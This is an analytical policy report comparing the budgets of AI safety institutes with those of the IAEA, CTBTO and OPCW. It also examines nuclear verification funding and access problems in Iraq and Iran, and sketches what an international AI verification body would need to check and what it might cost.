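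The common objection to the last two arrangements is that the checker needs the company's goodwill. An auditor who writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract, and a non-profit evaluator who does so may lose access to the next model. Even without a bribe, the auditor can give the company the benefit of the doubt too often. A well-known example from financial auditing is Arthur Andersen, which in 2000 earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts.

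IAEA inspectors don't depend on the plant they inspect in this way, but they aren't fully independent of the governments they inspect. Those governments fund part of the Agency's budget, and some sit on its Board. In 2023 Iran barred several experienced inspectors, as its agreement allowed. However, a country can't hire a more lenient agency.

Supporters of the new laws reply that licensing and disclosure can limit the problem. A licensed auditor risks losing its licence as well as a client, and disclosure lets outsiders see who paid. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the Californian law on the register, argues that industry cannot "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Even an auditor paid by the company is better than self-assessment. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a public board to inspect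 auditors and barred them from selling most other services to the companies they audit.

A licence gives an auditor more reason to be honest when the auditor has more clients. Suppose an auditor has five clients that each pay $2 million a year, and one will leave if its report is harsh. An honest report costs the auditor $2 million. A softened report keeps the client, but if the regulator finds out, the auditor loses its licence and all $10 million. Honesty is more profitable if the chance of discovery is above 20%. An auditor with a single client has no such reason to be honest, because it loses the same $2 million whether the client leaves or the regulator revokes its licence.

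Few companies are large enough to fall under the Illinois law, so a specialist audit firm might well have only one or two clients. A big accounting firm has far more business to lose, and California makes it easier for such firms to meet its rules, but they know much less about testing AI models. The state could instead choose the auditor and charge the developers. Illinois already plans to recover its administrative costs from developers, so it would need the power to choose the auditor but no new way to collect the money.

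## How do the budgets compare on a common basis?

In US dollars, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has about 42% as much money for 2026 as the IAEA's verification programme, and CAISI, the American centre, has about 5%. The bodies rank in a completely different order when compared by spending per employee, per country or per dollar of industry investment.

### The exchange rates

All yearly budgets are for 2026 or the financial year that overlaps most with it. The British financial year runs from April 2026 to March 2027 and the American one from October 2025 to September 2026, so each includes nine months of 2026.

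The conversions use average exchange rates for 2025 because the 2026 averages won't be available until the year ends. According to the Federal Reserve's *Foreign Exchange Rates*, a euro was worth $1.1306 that year, a pound $1.3192 and an Australian dollar $0.6450. One US dollar bought C$1.3973, S$1.3065 or ₹87.15.

Other reasonable exchange rates give nearly the same answer. The European Central Bank's averages, in the Bank of Finland's *Average annual exchange rates for the year 2025*, are $1.1300 to the euro and, by calculation, about $1.319 to the pound. At the Federal Reserve's averages for July 2026, the dollar sums for IAEA verification, the CTBTO and AISI would be 0.5% to 1.5% higher, and AISI would still have 42% as much as IAEA verification. India's sum would be about 9% lower and Australia's about 8% higher, but neither is large enough to change the comparison.

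The nuclear bodies' budget documents can lead to a much larger error. The IAEA draws up its budget tables at a rate of €1 to $1, and the CTBTO adds its euros and dollars together at the same rate. Reading the IAEA's €171.4 million as $171.4 million understates the cost of verification by 10%.

### Four conversions

The IAEA's €171.4 million for verification is really a sum in two currencies, €144.96 million and $26.46 million, because some of the Agency's costs are in dollars. Only the euro part needs converting:

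€144.96 million × 1.1306 = $163.89 million

$163.89 million + $26.46 million = $190.35 million

Multiplying the whole €171.4 million by the exchange rate would give $193.8 million, which is slightly too high because part of the budget is already in dollars. At this rate the programme is worth €168.4 million, about €3 million less than in the Agency's tables. The difference isn't a cut, because the dollar part still covers the same dollar costs.

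Voluntary money raises the IAEA figure, but nobody can know how much will reach verification in 2026 until the Agency closes its accounts. Members' €1.0 million for capital brings the total to $191.5 million. If donors paid for all €51.3 million of unfunded work, they would add $58.0 million:

$191.5 million + $58.0 million = $249.5 million

If donors paid for half of it, the total would be about $220 million.

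For the CTBTO, the members' contributions are $80.6 million and €58.7 million:

€58.7 million × 1.1306 = $66.4 million

$80.6 million + $66.4 million = $147.0 million

This is $2 million less than at the July 2025 rate the CTBTO uses, because the euro was worth more that month than on average over the year.

AISI's budget is entirely in pounds. DSIT plans £60 million for 2026/27:

£60 million × 1.3192 = $79.2 million

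The £66 million for 2025/26 comes to $87.1 million.

### The main comparison

The table adds the other AI institutes that have an official figure for a known number of years. It shows multi-year sums as yearly averages.

| Body | Official amount for one year | US$ million | Share of IAEA verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA verification, regular running costs | €145.0 million + $26.5 million | 190.4 | 100% |
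| IAEA verification, if donors paid for everything planned | the above + €52.3 million | 249.5 | 131% |
| CTBTO | $80.6 million + €58.7 million | 147.0 | 77% |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | roughly €80 million | about 90 | about 48% |
| UK AISI, 2026/27 | £60 million | 79.2 | 42% |
| US CAISI, fiscal 2026 | up to $10 million | 10.0 | 5% |
| Canada's institute | C$10 million | 7.2 | 4% |
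| EU AI Office, outside technical help only | €3.0 million | 3.4 | 2% |
| India's institute | ₹40.9 million | 0.5 | 0.2% |

Australia's A$29.9 million is worth $19.3 million, but it cannot be averaged by year because no period is given. Singapore's S$50 million is worth $38.3 million and also covers research on other subjects.

The five AI rows add up to about $100 million, or 53% of the IAEA's regular verification budget. Britain's AISI accounts for almost four-fifths of that, and the other four come to $21 million, or 11% of the IAEA budget. The total excludes the institutes in Japan, South Korea and France, whose costs are included in other organisations' budgets, and the AI Office's staff. If the office's 125 employees cost as much as the average IAEA employee, they would add about $18 million, though many of them do other work.

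CAISI's share would rise to 15% if Congress approved the $28.0 million that Gates and Szakal list for CAISI in fiscal 2027. AISI would then have 2.8 times as much as CAISI, down from eight times now.

The share also depends on which part of the IAEA's budget one uses. AISI's budget is 16% of the Agency's whole regular budget of about $492 million, but verification is the closer match to what AISI does.

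### The chemical weapons inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members. Its inspectors watched states destroy their declared stockpiles until the last of them, the United States, finished in July 2023. They also visit ordinary chemical plants to check that nobody is making banned substances.

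The OPCW has roughly €80 million a year (about $90 million), only slightly more than AISI, although its members include nearly every country in the world. Part of that goes to administration and to helping members protect themselves against chemical attack. Its inspections cost less than nuclear safeguards because most chemical plants present little risk and the treaty doesn't require inspectors to keep a running account of every dangerous chemical a country holds.

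Comparing the IAEA with the OPCW shows how much the cost of verification can vary. The IAEA spends about twice as much on verification as the OPCW spends in total, for almost the same number of countries.

### Spending per employee

The IAEA's Department of Safeguards probably has around 800 staff, so its regular budget is about $238,000 per employee, or $312,000 with all voluntary money included. The larger figure may be more accurate, because donors pay for some of the staff. The IAEA's 2024 accounts show that pay and benefits rose by €50.5 million, or 14.6%, and list an increase in posts funded by voluntary money among the main causes. That implies a pay bill of about €396 million for the whole Agency, compared with €324.1 million in the 2026 regular budget.

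The CTBTO has 325 staff and spends about $452,000 per person. The OPCW has around 500 staff and spends about $180,000 per person. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and also employs non-technical staff, so it spends less than $790,000 per person.

These averages cover more than salaries. If 100 technical employees at AISI each cost £130,000 a year, the total would be $17 million, or 22% of the budget. The rest would pay for other staff, contractors, computing and grants. The CTBTO's average is also high because it pays outside contractors to keep its stations running. A high budget per employee therefore mostly reflects spending on outside goods and services.

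No staff count for CAISI is precise enough to calculate its budget per person. If AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, as Transformer reported, and eight times its budget, AISI spends at most about 2.6 times as much per person.

### Spending per country

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, so its verification work costs about $1.0 million per state. Kristine Madden, an IAEA safeguards evaluator, writes in *Viewpoint* that the number of states has since reached 192, which barely changes the cost per state. The CTBTO costs $0.79 million for each of its 187 members, and the OPCW costs $0.47 million per member.

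AISI costs $79 million for one country, and CAISI costs $10 million. AISI therefore costs 79 times as much per country as the IAEA's inspectors, but this ratio is a poor measure of efficiency because AISI tests models used all over the world and other governments can read its published results for free. The IAEA also spends its money unevenly across states. If one counts only the 59 states where it keeps equipment, it costs $3.2 million per state.

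It is more useful to compare what each government pays towards IAEA verification with what it spends on its own AI institute. The IAEA bases its members' shares of the budget on the United Nations scale, under which Britain pays about 4% and the United States 22%. The IAEA's own percentages differ slightly, but at the UN percentages Britain's share of the regular verification budget would be $7.6 million and the American share $42 million. On these estimates, Britain spends about ten times as much on AISI as on IAEA verification, while the United States spends about four times as much on IAEA verification as on CAISI.

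### Spending per site or developer

The IAEA's $190.4 million works out to $136,000 for each of the 1,400 locations it covered in 2025. The OPCW's average is about $18,000 for each of the roughly 5,000 industrial plants its inspectors may visit, but they visit only a small share of these in a year. The CTBTO has no list of sites to inspect because it monitors the whole planet for explosions.

CAISI had access agreements with three frontier developers by March 2026, so its budget comes to $3.3 million per developer. AISI would spend $4.0 million per developer even if it covered 20 companies, and $7.9 million if it covered ten. Each figure is at least 24 times the IAEA's cost per location.

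A developer isn't very comparable to a location, though, because many of the IAEA's locations need little checking, while a frontier developer may release several models a year that each need their own tests. A country with a nuclear industry may be a better match for a developer. The IAEA spends an average of $3.2 million on each state where it keeps equipment, almost the same as CAISI spends on each developer.

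### Spending against the industry's investment

In the spring, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. For every million dollars of that planned 2026 investment, AISI spends $109 and CAISI spends $14. The five AI rows in the main table total $138 per million.

The International Energy Agency has recently estimated investment in nuclear power at around $70 billion a year, including extending the life of old reactors. IAEA verification costs about $2,700 per million dollars of that investment, or 20 times the combined figure for AI. Chemical companies probably invest $200 billion to $300 billion a year, which would put the OPCW at $300 to $450 per million.

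The $725 billion includes spending unrelated to frontier AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and all four companies' data centres for ordinary software. It leaves out other AI investment, including that of Chinese companies. Annual investment is an imperfect measure for the nuclear industry too, because inspectors must account for all the material a country already has, however little it invests this year.

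This ratio can also change quickly. AISI's £66 million budget for 2025/26 equaled $212 for every million dollars the four companies invested in 2025. A year later, its budget was 9% smaller and their planned investment was 77% larger, so the ratio had fallen by almost half. The IAEA's ratio changes more slowly because new reactors take years to build.

### How the order changes

| Measure | IAEA verification | CTBTO | OPCW | UK AISI | US CAISI |
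|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $190 million | $147 million | about $90 million | $79 million | $10 million |
| Per employee | about $238,000 | $452,000 | about $180,000 | under $790,000 | – |
| Per country | $1.0 million | $0.79 million | $0.47 million | $79 million | $10 million |
| Per location, plant or developer | $136,000 | – | about $18,000 | $4.0 million, if 20 developers | $3.3 million |
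| Per $1 million of industry investment | about $2,700 | – | $300 to $450 | $109 | $14 |

The IAEA spends the most in total and relative to industry investment, while AISI spends the most per country and probably per developer. CAISI has the smallest budget of the five, yet it spends more per country than any of the three international bodies. Someone could use correct arithmetic to argue either that governments already spend generously on AI oversight, by citing spending per developer, or that they don't, by citing spending relative to industry investment.

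### Costs that don't match

Counting half of the IAEA's central administration as a verification cost would raise the regular figure by about $53 million to $243 million, and AISI's budget would equal 33% of it instead of 42%. The CTBTO's $147 million already includes administration. If about 80% of that pays for verification, the comparable sum is $118 million, and AISI's budget is 67% of it instead of 54%. AISI may get legal help, office space or payroll services from its ministry, and it uses public computers that it doesn't pay for.

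AISI's budget also includes grants to outside researchers, some of whom study how to make future systems controllable. That work is research rather than testing. If, for illustration, a quarter of the £60 million went to grants, £45 million ($59 million) would remain for everything else. Some of the IAEA's spending on new methods is also research, though most of it is for instruments that inspectors will use.

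Pay also differs. International civil servants generally don't pay national income tax, so the IAEA's average staff cost of €130,000, about $147,000, provides more take-home pay than the same sum would at a British ministry. AI engineers can also earn much more in private companies than most nuclear inspectors could. A million dollars may therefore hire fewer suitable people at an AI institute than at the IAEA.

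Unlike a national institute, an international inspectorate has to pay to send staff and equipment across the world, work in several languages and negotiate access with each government. But its members don't each have to build the same system. If ten countries each set up an institute like AISI to test the same models, they would together spend $792 million a year, four times the IAEA's regular verification budget, and duplicate much of the work.

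### The ratios that survive

AISI's budget is between about a fifth and 46% of the IAEA's verification budget, depending on which reasonable assumptions one uses. The high figure compares AISI's £66 million for 2025/26 with only the IAEA's regular running costs. The low figure compares $59 million with $302 million. The $59 million is AISI's £60 million less a quarter for grants, and the $302 million includes all the voluntary money the IAEA seeks and half of its central administration costs.

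CAISI's budget ranges from 3% of the IAEA's costs, when those costs are at their highest, to 15%, when they are at their lowest and CAISI receives the full $28.0 million. Britain's institute has more money than CAISI in every case, although other American agencies also pay for some testing.

The gap relative to investment would remain even if much of the $725 billion were not for AI. If only half of it were, the institutes in the main table would spend $276 per million dollars of investment, and IAEA verification would still spend about ten times as much. The two rates would be equal only if about 5% of the $725 billion, or $37 billion, counted as investment in the AI industry.

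## Is nuclear verification itself adequately funded?

The IAEA is a good benchmark for other kinds of oversight only if its verification budget is close to what verification requires. Members negotiate that budget, and the governments that pay the most have held it down for much of the last forty years. Some of them also pay late. But the Agency's most serious failures, in Iraq before 1991 and in Iran since 2025, came from a lack of access, which a larger budget would not have secured.

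### Forty years of restraint

*Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a Korea Times article by former Australian officials John Carlson and John Tilemann, traces the IAEA's flat budgets to the Geneva Group, a group of large, mostly Western contributors that has worked since the 1960s to hold down the costs of international organisations. In the 1980s the group began to press for zero real growth throughout the UN system, regardless of what each organisation did, and it later moved to zero nominal growth. Tilemann was chief of staff to two IAEA directors general, so he writes from the Agency's side.

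The IAEA's regular budget hardly rose in real terms between the mid-1980s and 2003, although safeguards had more and more to cover. The number of power reactors worldwide grew from about 360 in 1985 to more than 410 in 1990. In the early 1990s, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil placed all their nuclear material under safeguards, as did new states that had inherited Soviet nuclear plants, such as Ukraine and Kazakhstan.

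In 2003 IAEA members agreed to raise the regular budget by roughly a tenth, in steps over four years, with most of the increase for safeguards. North Korea had announced in January that it was leaving the NPT, and in February the Agency's Director General had visited a large enrichment plant that Iran had been secretly building at Natanz. The United States, which had long favoured restraint, supported the increase. Spread over the 18 years since 1985, the increase amounts to real growth of about half a percent a year. The workload had been growing throughout that time, so alarm over North Korea and Iran probably did more to persuade members than the workload did.

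In 2008, a commission of outside experts led by Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico, recommended that member states double the IAEA's budget by 2020. This would have raised the regular budget from a little under €300 million to almost €600 million before inflation. The 2026 budget is €442.1 million, and most of the increase since 2008 has only kept up with prices. The commission's figure is the nearest thing to an outside estimate of what the IAEA needs, but it covered the whole agency, including its work on medicine and nuclear power. The Director General who chose the commission's members also wanted a larger budget.

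Voluntary contributions filled part of the gap. Carlson and Tilemann write that some governments insisted on frozen budgets whatever the real costs, then paid extra for the programmes they considered vital. The IAEA's total resources have therefore grown faster than its regular budget, but the extra money has gone where donors preferred.

### Two skipped price adjustments

The table shows, in millions of euros, how much verification loses in funding for running costs because members rejected the secretariat's price adjustments of 3.8% for 2026 and 2027.

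| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members pay | 171.4 | 171.4 | 171.4 |
| What they would pay with both adjustments | 171.4 | 177.9 | 184.7 |
| Difference | 0 | 6.5 | 13.3 |
| What €171.4 million buys, at 2025 prices | 171.4 | 165.1 | 159.1 |

At 3.8% annual price growth, the same cash buys about 7% less in 2027 than it did in 2025 (1 ÷ 1.038² = 92.8%). The €13.3 million shortfall would pay for about 100 people at the Agency's average staff cost, in a department of around 800. If members kept the freeze until 2030, the loss of purchasing power would reach 17%.

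Counting only consumer price inflation of 2% a year, the loss by 2027 would be about 4%, or €7 million. The true figure probably lies between the two estimates, because the secretariat has already saved money on staff benefits. Those savings also make it harder to recruit nuclear engineers, for whom the Agency competes with industry and national regulators.

In the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026), EU members and several neighbouring countries called repeated budget freezes "real cuts" that the IAEA could not sustain without harm to its programmes. They added that the agency's legal obligations would probably require more money, because the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities under safeguards keep growing. They still supported the frozen budget for the sake of consensus.

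### More material, the same number of visits

The Agency now covers about 7% more locations than in 2018 with about the same number of visits. The amount of nuclear material grows even when no new plant opens, because reactors keep producing spent fuel. A large reactor unloads about 20 tonnes of spent fuel a year, of which about 1% is plutonium. That adds some 200 kg of plutonium a year, or 25 significant quantities.

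Inspection workload grows much more slowly than the tonnage of material under safeguards. Once spent fuel is in a closed cask with a seal on the lid and a camera in the hall, inspectors can check it in minutes, and ten more casks in the same hall add little time to the visit. A budget that rose in line with tonnage would soon be far too large. The number and type of facilities are a better guide to how much funding inspections need.

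On these figures, the freeze will probably spread the visits even more thinly unless cameras and software can make up the difference. The figures give no reason to think the Agency needs several times its present budget to keep checking the plants it can already enter.

### Running out of cash

Even a sufficient budget doesn't help the IAEA until members pay it. Under the agency's financial rules, contributions are due in full by the first day of the year or within 30 days of the request, whichever is later. At the end of 2025, members still owed €124.2 million. The EU called the increase in unpaid contributions unprecedented and put the sum at nearly a third of that year's dues. Dues for 2026 are €439.0 million, and if those for 2025 were similar, the share was closer to 28%. The €124.2 million may also include debts from earlier years.

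The Agency spends about €36 million a month from its regular budget, so the missing money would have covered nearly three and a half months. It still spent 99.8% of the 2025 budget, presumably by drawing on cash in hand and payments it received on older debts, which would have left it with little to start 2026.

In June 2026 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that the Agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not paid for the year, including some of those with the largest shares, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a statement from the same meeting. The size of the unpaid shares matters much more than the number of late payers, because a country at the bottom of the United Nations scale, with a share of 0.001%, would owe the Agency only about €4,400 a year.

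The United States and China together account for 45% of the budget, or about €198 million in dues each year, and Carlson and Tilemann report that both have increasingly failed to pay on time. The two countries could account for all of the unpaid €124.2 million even if they had paid more than a third of a year's dues. This is only an inference, because the EU did not break the total down by country.

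Some of the American delay is routine. Since the 1980s the United States has paid certain dues to UN bodies up to a year late, partly because its financial year starts in October. If a quarter of the money arrives in the last months of the year, the Agency will have the least cash in late summer, which is when the shortages of 2023 and 2026 became critical.

The Agency did not shut down in August. Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026) reports that Grossi opened its General Conference in Vienna on 14 September. He briefed the Board again in November. Carlson and Tilemann still described an ongoing crisis on 9 September. It is unclear how the Agency kept operating past August. A large member may have paid part of its debt, or the Agency may have postponed enough spending to keep paying salaries.

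A similar shortage in 2023 ended when members paid. That September, Grossi warned the Board that "we will run out of money" within a month, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid contributions | over €200 million in September | €124.2 million at the end of 2025 |
| Members behind with payment | 44% | more than half, in June |
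| Director General's warning | Money for about a month | Money until mid-August |
| What followed | Members paid and the Agency recovered in 2024 | The Agency kept working, but the shortage continued into September |

The €124.2 million owed at the end of December is more worrying than the larger debt of September 2023, because many members have yet to pay in September, while nearly all should have paid by the end of December. Grossi told the Board in 2023 that the only comparable case was in 1995, so the Agency went 28 years between its first and second emergencies and less than three between its second and third.

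He also thanked the American ambassador in 2023 for letting the Agency use some money "in a creative way" to get through the month. This probably meant the United States let the Agency spend American money given for another purpose. Such favours leave the Agency dependent on the goodwill of a government that is behind on its dues.

Members lose their vote once they owe two full years of contributions, which is a weak penalty for not paying. The IAEA's *Situation des contributions financières à l'AIEA* (2025) lists the members in that position and the minimum payment each must make to regain its vote. A country with a 20% share owes about €88 million a year, so it could run up a debt of nearly €176 million and still vote. That debt would be more than all members together pay for a year of verification.

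The secretariat has proposed enlarging its reserve, the Working Capital Fund, to one-twelfth of the annual regular budget, or about €37 million. A reserve of that size would have delayed the 2026 crisis from mid-August to mid-September at best. EU governments support the idea, and members are due to discuss the details in 2027.

The chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, shows what can happen when a reserve runs out. In November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its $91 million budget and had used up an €8 million reserve, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. By October the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution, leaving about €13.6 million unpaid, roughly two-thirds of the shortfall. The head of the OPCW decided to pause operational activities in December, and the organisation's work on destroying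 banned munitions in Syria may have to stop.

Late payment can also be a way to apply pressure. Carlson and Tilemann call the American and Chinese delays "bullying behaviour" that could sway the Agency's priorities. TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors* reports that Grossi, a candidate for UN secretary-general, said in August that he did not find it "illogical" for Washington to withhold money from a UN it was unhappy with, though he called the dues an obligation. He was speaking about the UN, but the same governments fund the IAEA.

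### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and through the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, near Baghdad. They counted the fuel for its research reactors and found all of it in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up any nuclear weapons programme and gave IAEA teams the right to go anywhere in the country. The teams found that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium by several methods and had been working on a bomb design. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, close to the buildings the inspectors had been visiting.

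The inspectors had missed Iraq's secret nuclear work because their job was to check the material that Iraq declared. They went to agreed points in declared buildings and compared what they found with the accounts. The accounts were right, but the secret work was elsewhere. The Agency had a legal right to ask for a "special inspection" if a country's information seemed inadequate, but it had never used this right to visit an undeclared site. It also had little information of its own about where to look.

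The IAEA decided where to inspect mainly by how much declared nuclear material a country had and how sensitive it was, so much of its effort went to countries with large civilian industries, such as West Germany, Japan and Canada. More money would hardly have helped under those rules, because doubling the budget would have paid for more visits to German and Japanese fuel plants and perhaps a few more to check Iraqi reactor fuel that was not missing.

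The remedy was mostly legal. The Board confirmed in 1992 that special inspections could cover undeclared sites, and in 1993 the Agency asked for one in North Korea, which refused. In 1997 the Board approved the model for the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it must tell the Agency about much more than its nuclear material, including its uranium mines, its factories for enrichment equipment and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors may visit these places at short notice and take samples.

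Under an Additional Protocol, Iraq would have had to describe all the buildings at Tuwaitha, and inspectors already on the site could have asked to enter any of them on two hours' notice. Iraq could have lied about what the buildings were for, but inspectors could have checked its description against satellite images or dust samples. In the 1980s they had no description to check. About 140 countries now have a protocol in force, though no country has to accept one.

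The protocol also required Agency staff to learn to analyse satellite images, trade data and microscopic particles, which helps explain why members agreed to the 2003 budget increase. It saved money too, because once the Agency is confident that a country has no hidden plants, it can visit the declared ones less often. A small amount of diverted fuel would be of little use without a secret place to process it.

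### Lost access in Iran

Iran has been under safeguards since the 1970s, and until June 2025 inspectors regularly verified its stock of enriched uranium. On 12 June the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. Israel began to attack Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three sites on 22 June. The Agency stopped its checks when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. This chronology comes from the Persian text of Grossi's 13 November 2026 report to the Board, published by the Iranian news site Tabnak.

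In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. Grossi replied that a country cannot suspend a safeguards agreement. The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September, and by November inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had not damaged, according to the IAEA (2025). On 20 November the Board passed another resolution on Iran, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

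In February 2026 renewed fighting stopped all inspections in Iran. Grossi told the Board that inspectors returned in early June, but only to the Russian-supplied power plant at Bushehr (IAEA, 2026). By September Iran had stopped all engagement with the Agency, according to Channel 8's *Grossi*. In November Grossi said the Agency still had no access to, or information about, declared facilities other than Bushehr, according to the Turkish news report *UAEA Genel Direktörü Grossi, İran nükleer programında müzakerelere dönüş çağrısı yaptı*.

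The Agency describes the result as a loss of "continuity of knowledge". Normally, inspectors don't have to remeasure a container if its seal and camera records are intact. Without that continuity, the old measurement shows only what was there on the last day of checking. Inspectors then have to find the material, measure it again, and explain any difference from an account that is almost a year and a half old.

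The material the Agency can't verify includes 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. Most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb is already done, because enriching natural uranium to 60% takes far more work than going from 60% to weapons grade. For highly enriched uranium, a significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235. If all 440 kg is enriched to 60%, it contains 264 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The Agency's inability to verify this uranium doesn't prove that Iran has diverted any of it, but the Agency can't rule that out.

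Inspectors are ready to return to Iran's damaged sites, but Iran won't let them in. ABNA24's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting* reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board in November that no technical obstacle prevents their return. Iran answers that the attacks and the threat of more are the obstacle, and that its enemies could use inspectors' findings to choose new targets. Its ambassador, Najafi (2025), likewise traced the situation to the American and Israeli attacks in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*. Neither side blames the Agency's budget.

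### Money or access?

Those who think safeguards are underfunded can point to a budget that loses value every year, cash that arrives late, and the Agency's dependence on donors for equipment. The Agency's own plans allow a rough estimate of the gap. Its plan for verification in 2027 comes to €214.2 million, including work that has no funding yet. Adding both price adjustments would bring the total to about €227 million, a third more than members will pay for running costs. The secretariat draws up these plans knowing what members are likely to accept, so the real need could be greater. The 2008 commission's advice to double the whole budget suggests an upper limit.

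Those who think access matters more than funding can point to Iraq and Iran, and to North Korea, which expelled the Agency's inspectors in 2009 and has not let them back. No plausible budget would have got inspectors into the buildings they needed to see. Even the rise in safeguards conclusions in 2025 came from better agreements with four countries.

Most of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different countries in mind. In the large majority that cooperate with inspectors, funding determines how often inspectors visit, how good their instruments are and how soon they notice a problem. In the few that shut inspectors out, extra money buys more satellite images and better analysis, which are useful but can't replace on-site measurements. People who worry about nuclear weapons worry mostly about those few countries, so a budget can be too small without being the system's main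 weakness.

The IAEA needs enough money to use its rights of access. Short-notice visits require inspectors who are free to travel, and dust samples require a laboratory with time to analyse them. If Iran opened its bombed sites now, the IAEA would have to replace destroyed cameras and seals and might have to look for uranium under rubble. Donors would probably have to provide much of the money.

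The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gives an idea of what such work costs when a country agrees to it. Iran accepted the closest monitoring the Agency had ever carried out in a country that had not lost a war, including daily access to its main enrichment plant and provisional use of an Additional Protocol. The Agency estimated the extra cost at about €9 million a year, less than the €13.3 million that the two skipped price adjustments will cut from verification in 2027. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran ended the extra monitoring in February 2021.

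## What would an international AI verification body have to do, and what would it cost?

The IAEA could estimate the cost of its extra work in Iran because the 2015 deal set out what inspectors had to check. Governments have no such agreement on AI. Proposals for an international body differ on what it should check, and none includes an estimate of its full cost. A rough calculation gives about €13 million a year for ordinary visits to 100 large computing sites, and about €184 million with resident inspectors, new equipment, model testing and higher pay. Some plausible changes to the assumptions raise the total above €600 million.

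### What the proposals would have it check

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman and two other founders wrote that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for AI far more capable than people. Under their proposal, an international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and limit how developers released their models. Tracking compute and electricity use would help it find these projects. Developers below the threshold would need no licence or audit.

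Academics, companies, governments and the UN Secretary-General proposed similar bodies around the same time, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Robert Trager of Oxford University and colleagues suggested a narrower one in 2023, modelled partly on the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. It would check whether each government regulates its own developers to an agreed standard and leave company inspections to those governments, so it would need far fewer inspectors.

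*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes much more. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research, and the parties would track AI chips to verify the limits. Article IX of another draft treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also place auditors inside some high-risk organisations, such as former AI research groups.

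Official proposals are vaguer. In September 2026 Norway and Finland proposed an international institution that would set standards, "facilitate verification" and bring countries together when AI systems reach certain capability levels (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the IAEA. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. The cost would depend on what "facilitating" verification means, which could be anything from publishing test methods to sending inspectors.

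Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, notes that Britain and the United States already test new models. He asks why the other 191 countries should not have the same assurance, and wants the UN to work inside AI laboratories as the IAEA works inside nuclear plants.

A treaty might not need a new inspectorate. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) found that past bilateral arms-control treaties used the two sides' own inspectors 95% of the time. They recommend a mixture of inspection arrangements for a future treaty with many members. If the United States and China made a bilateral deal, they might inspect each other, and most of the cost would fall on two national budgets.

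Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break verification into goals that amount to four tasks:

- find the large computing sites, including any that a country hides
- confirm what the known sites are used for
- check that declared training runs took place as declared
- test the models against the agreed rules

The analysis covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, so the verification body would not have to police ordinary users or small companies.

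### Finding the sites

Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Below that, data centres become harder to tell apart from other buildings.

The research group Epoch AI has used satellite images, permits and company documents to identify sites that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so governments with intelligence agencies could find more. Epoch traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners.

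New chips are easier to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. If inspectors recorded each chip at the factory and tracked it to its destination, they would mostly need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search to be the first part of the system to fail if small clusters become powerful enough to be dangerous, because the number of possible hiding places would grow quickly.

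The body would also have to confirm that declared chips stay where they should be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install cameras, which they could start immediately if they had access. Random checks would make the counting manageable. If 1% of the chips at a site were dummies, a random sample of 230 would have about a 90% chance of including at least one.

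Inspectors would have to check that machines work, which takes longer than reading serial numbers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who are accused of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used non-working copies of servers with false serial-number stickers to fool inspectors, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.
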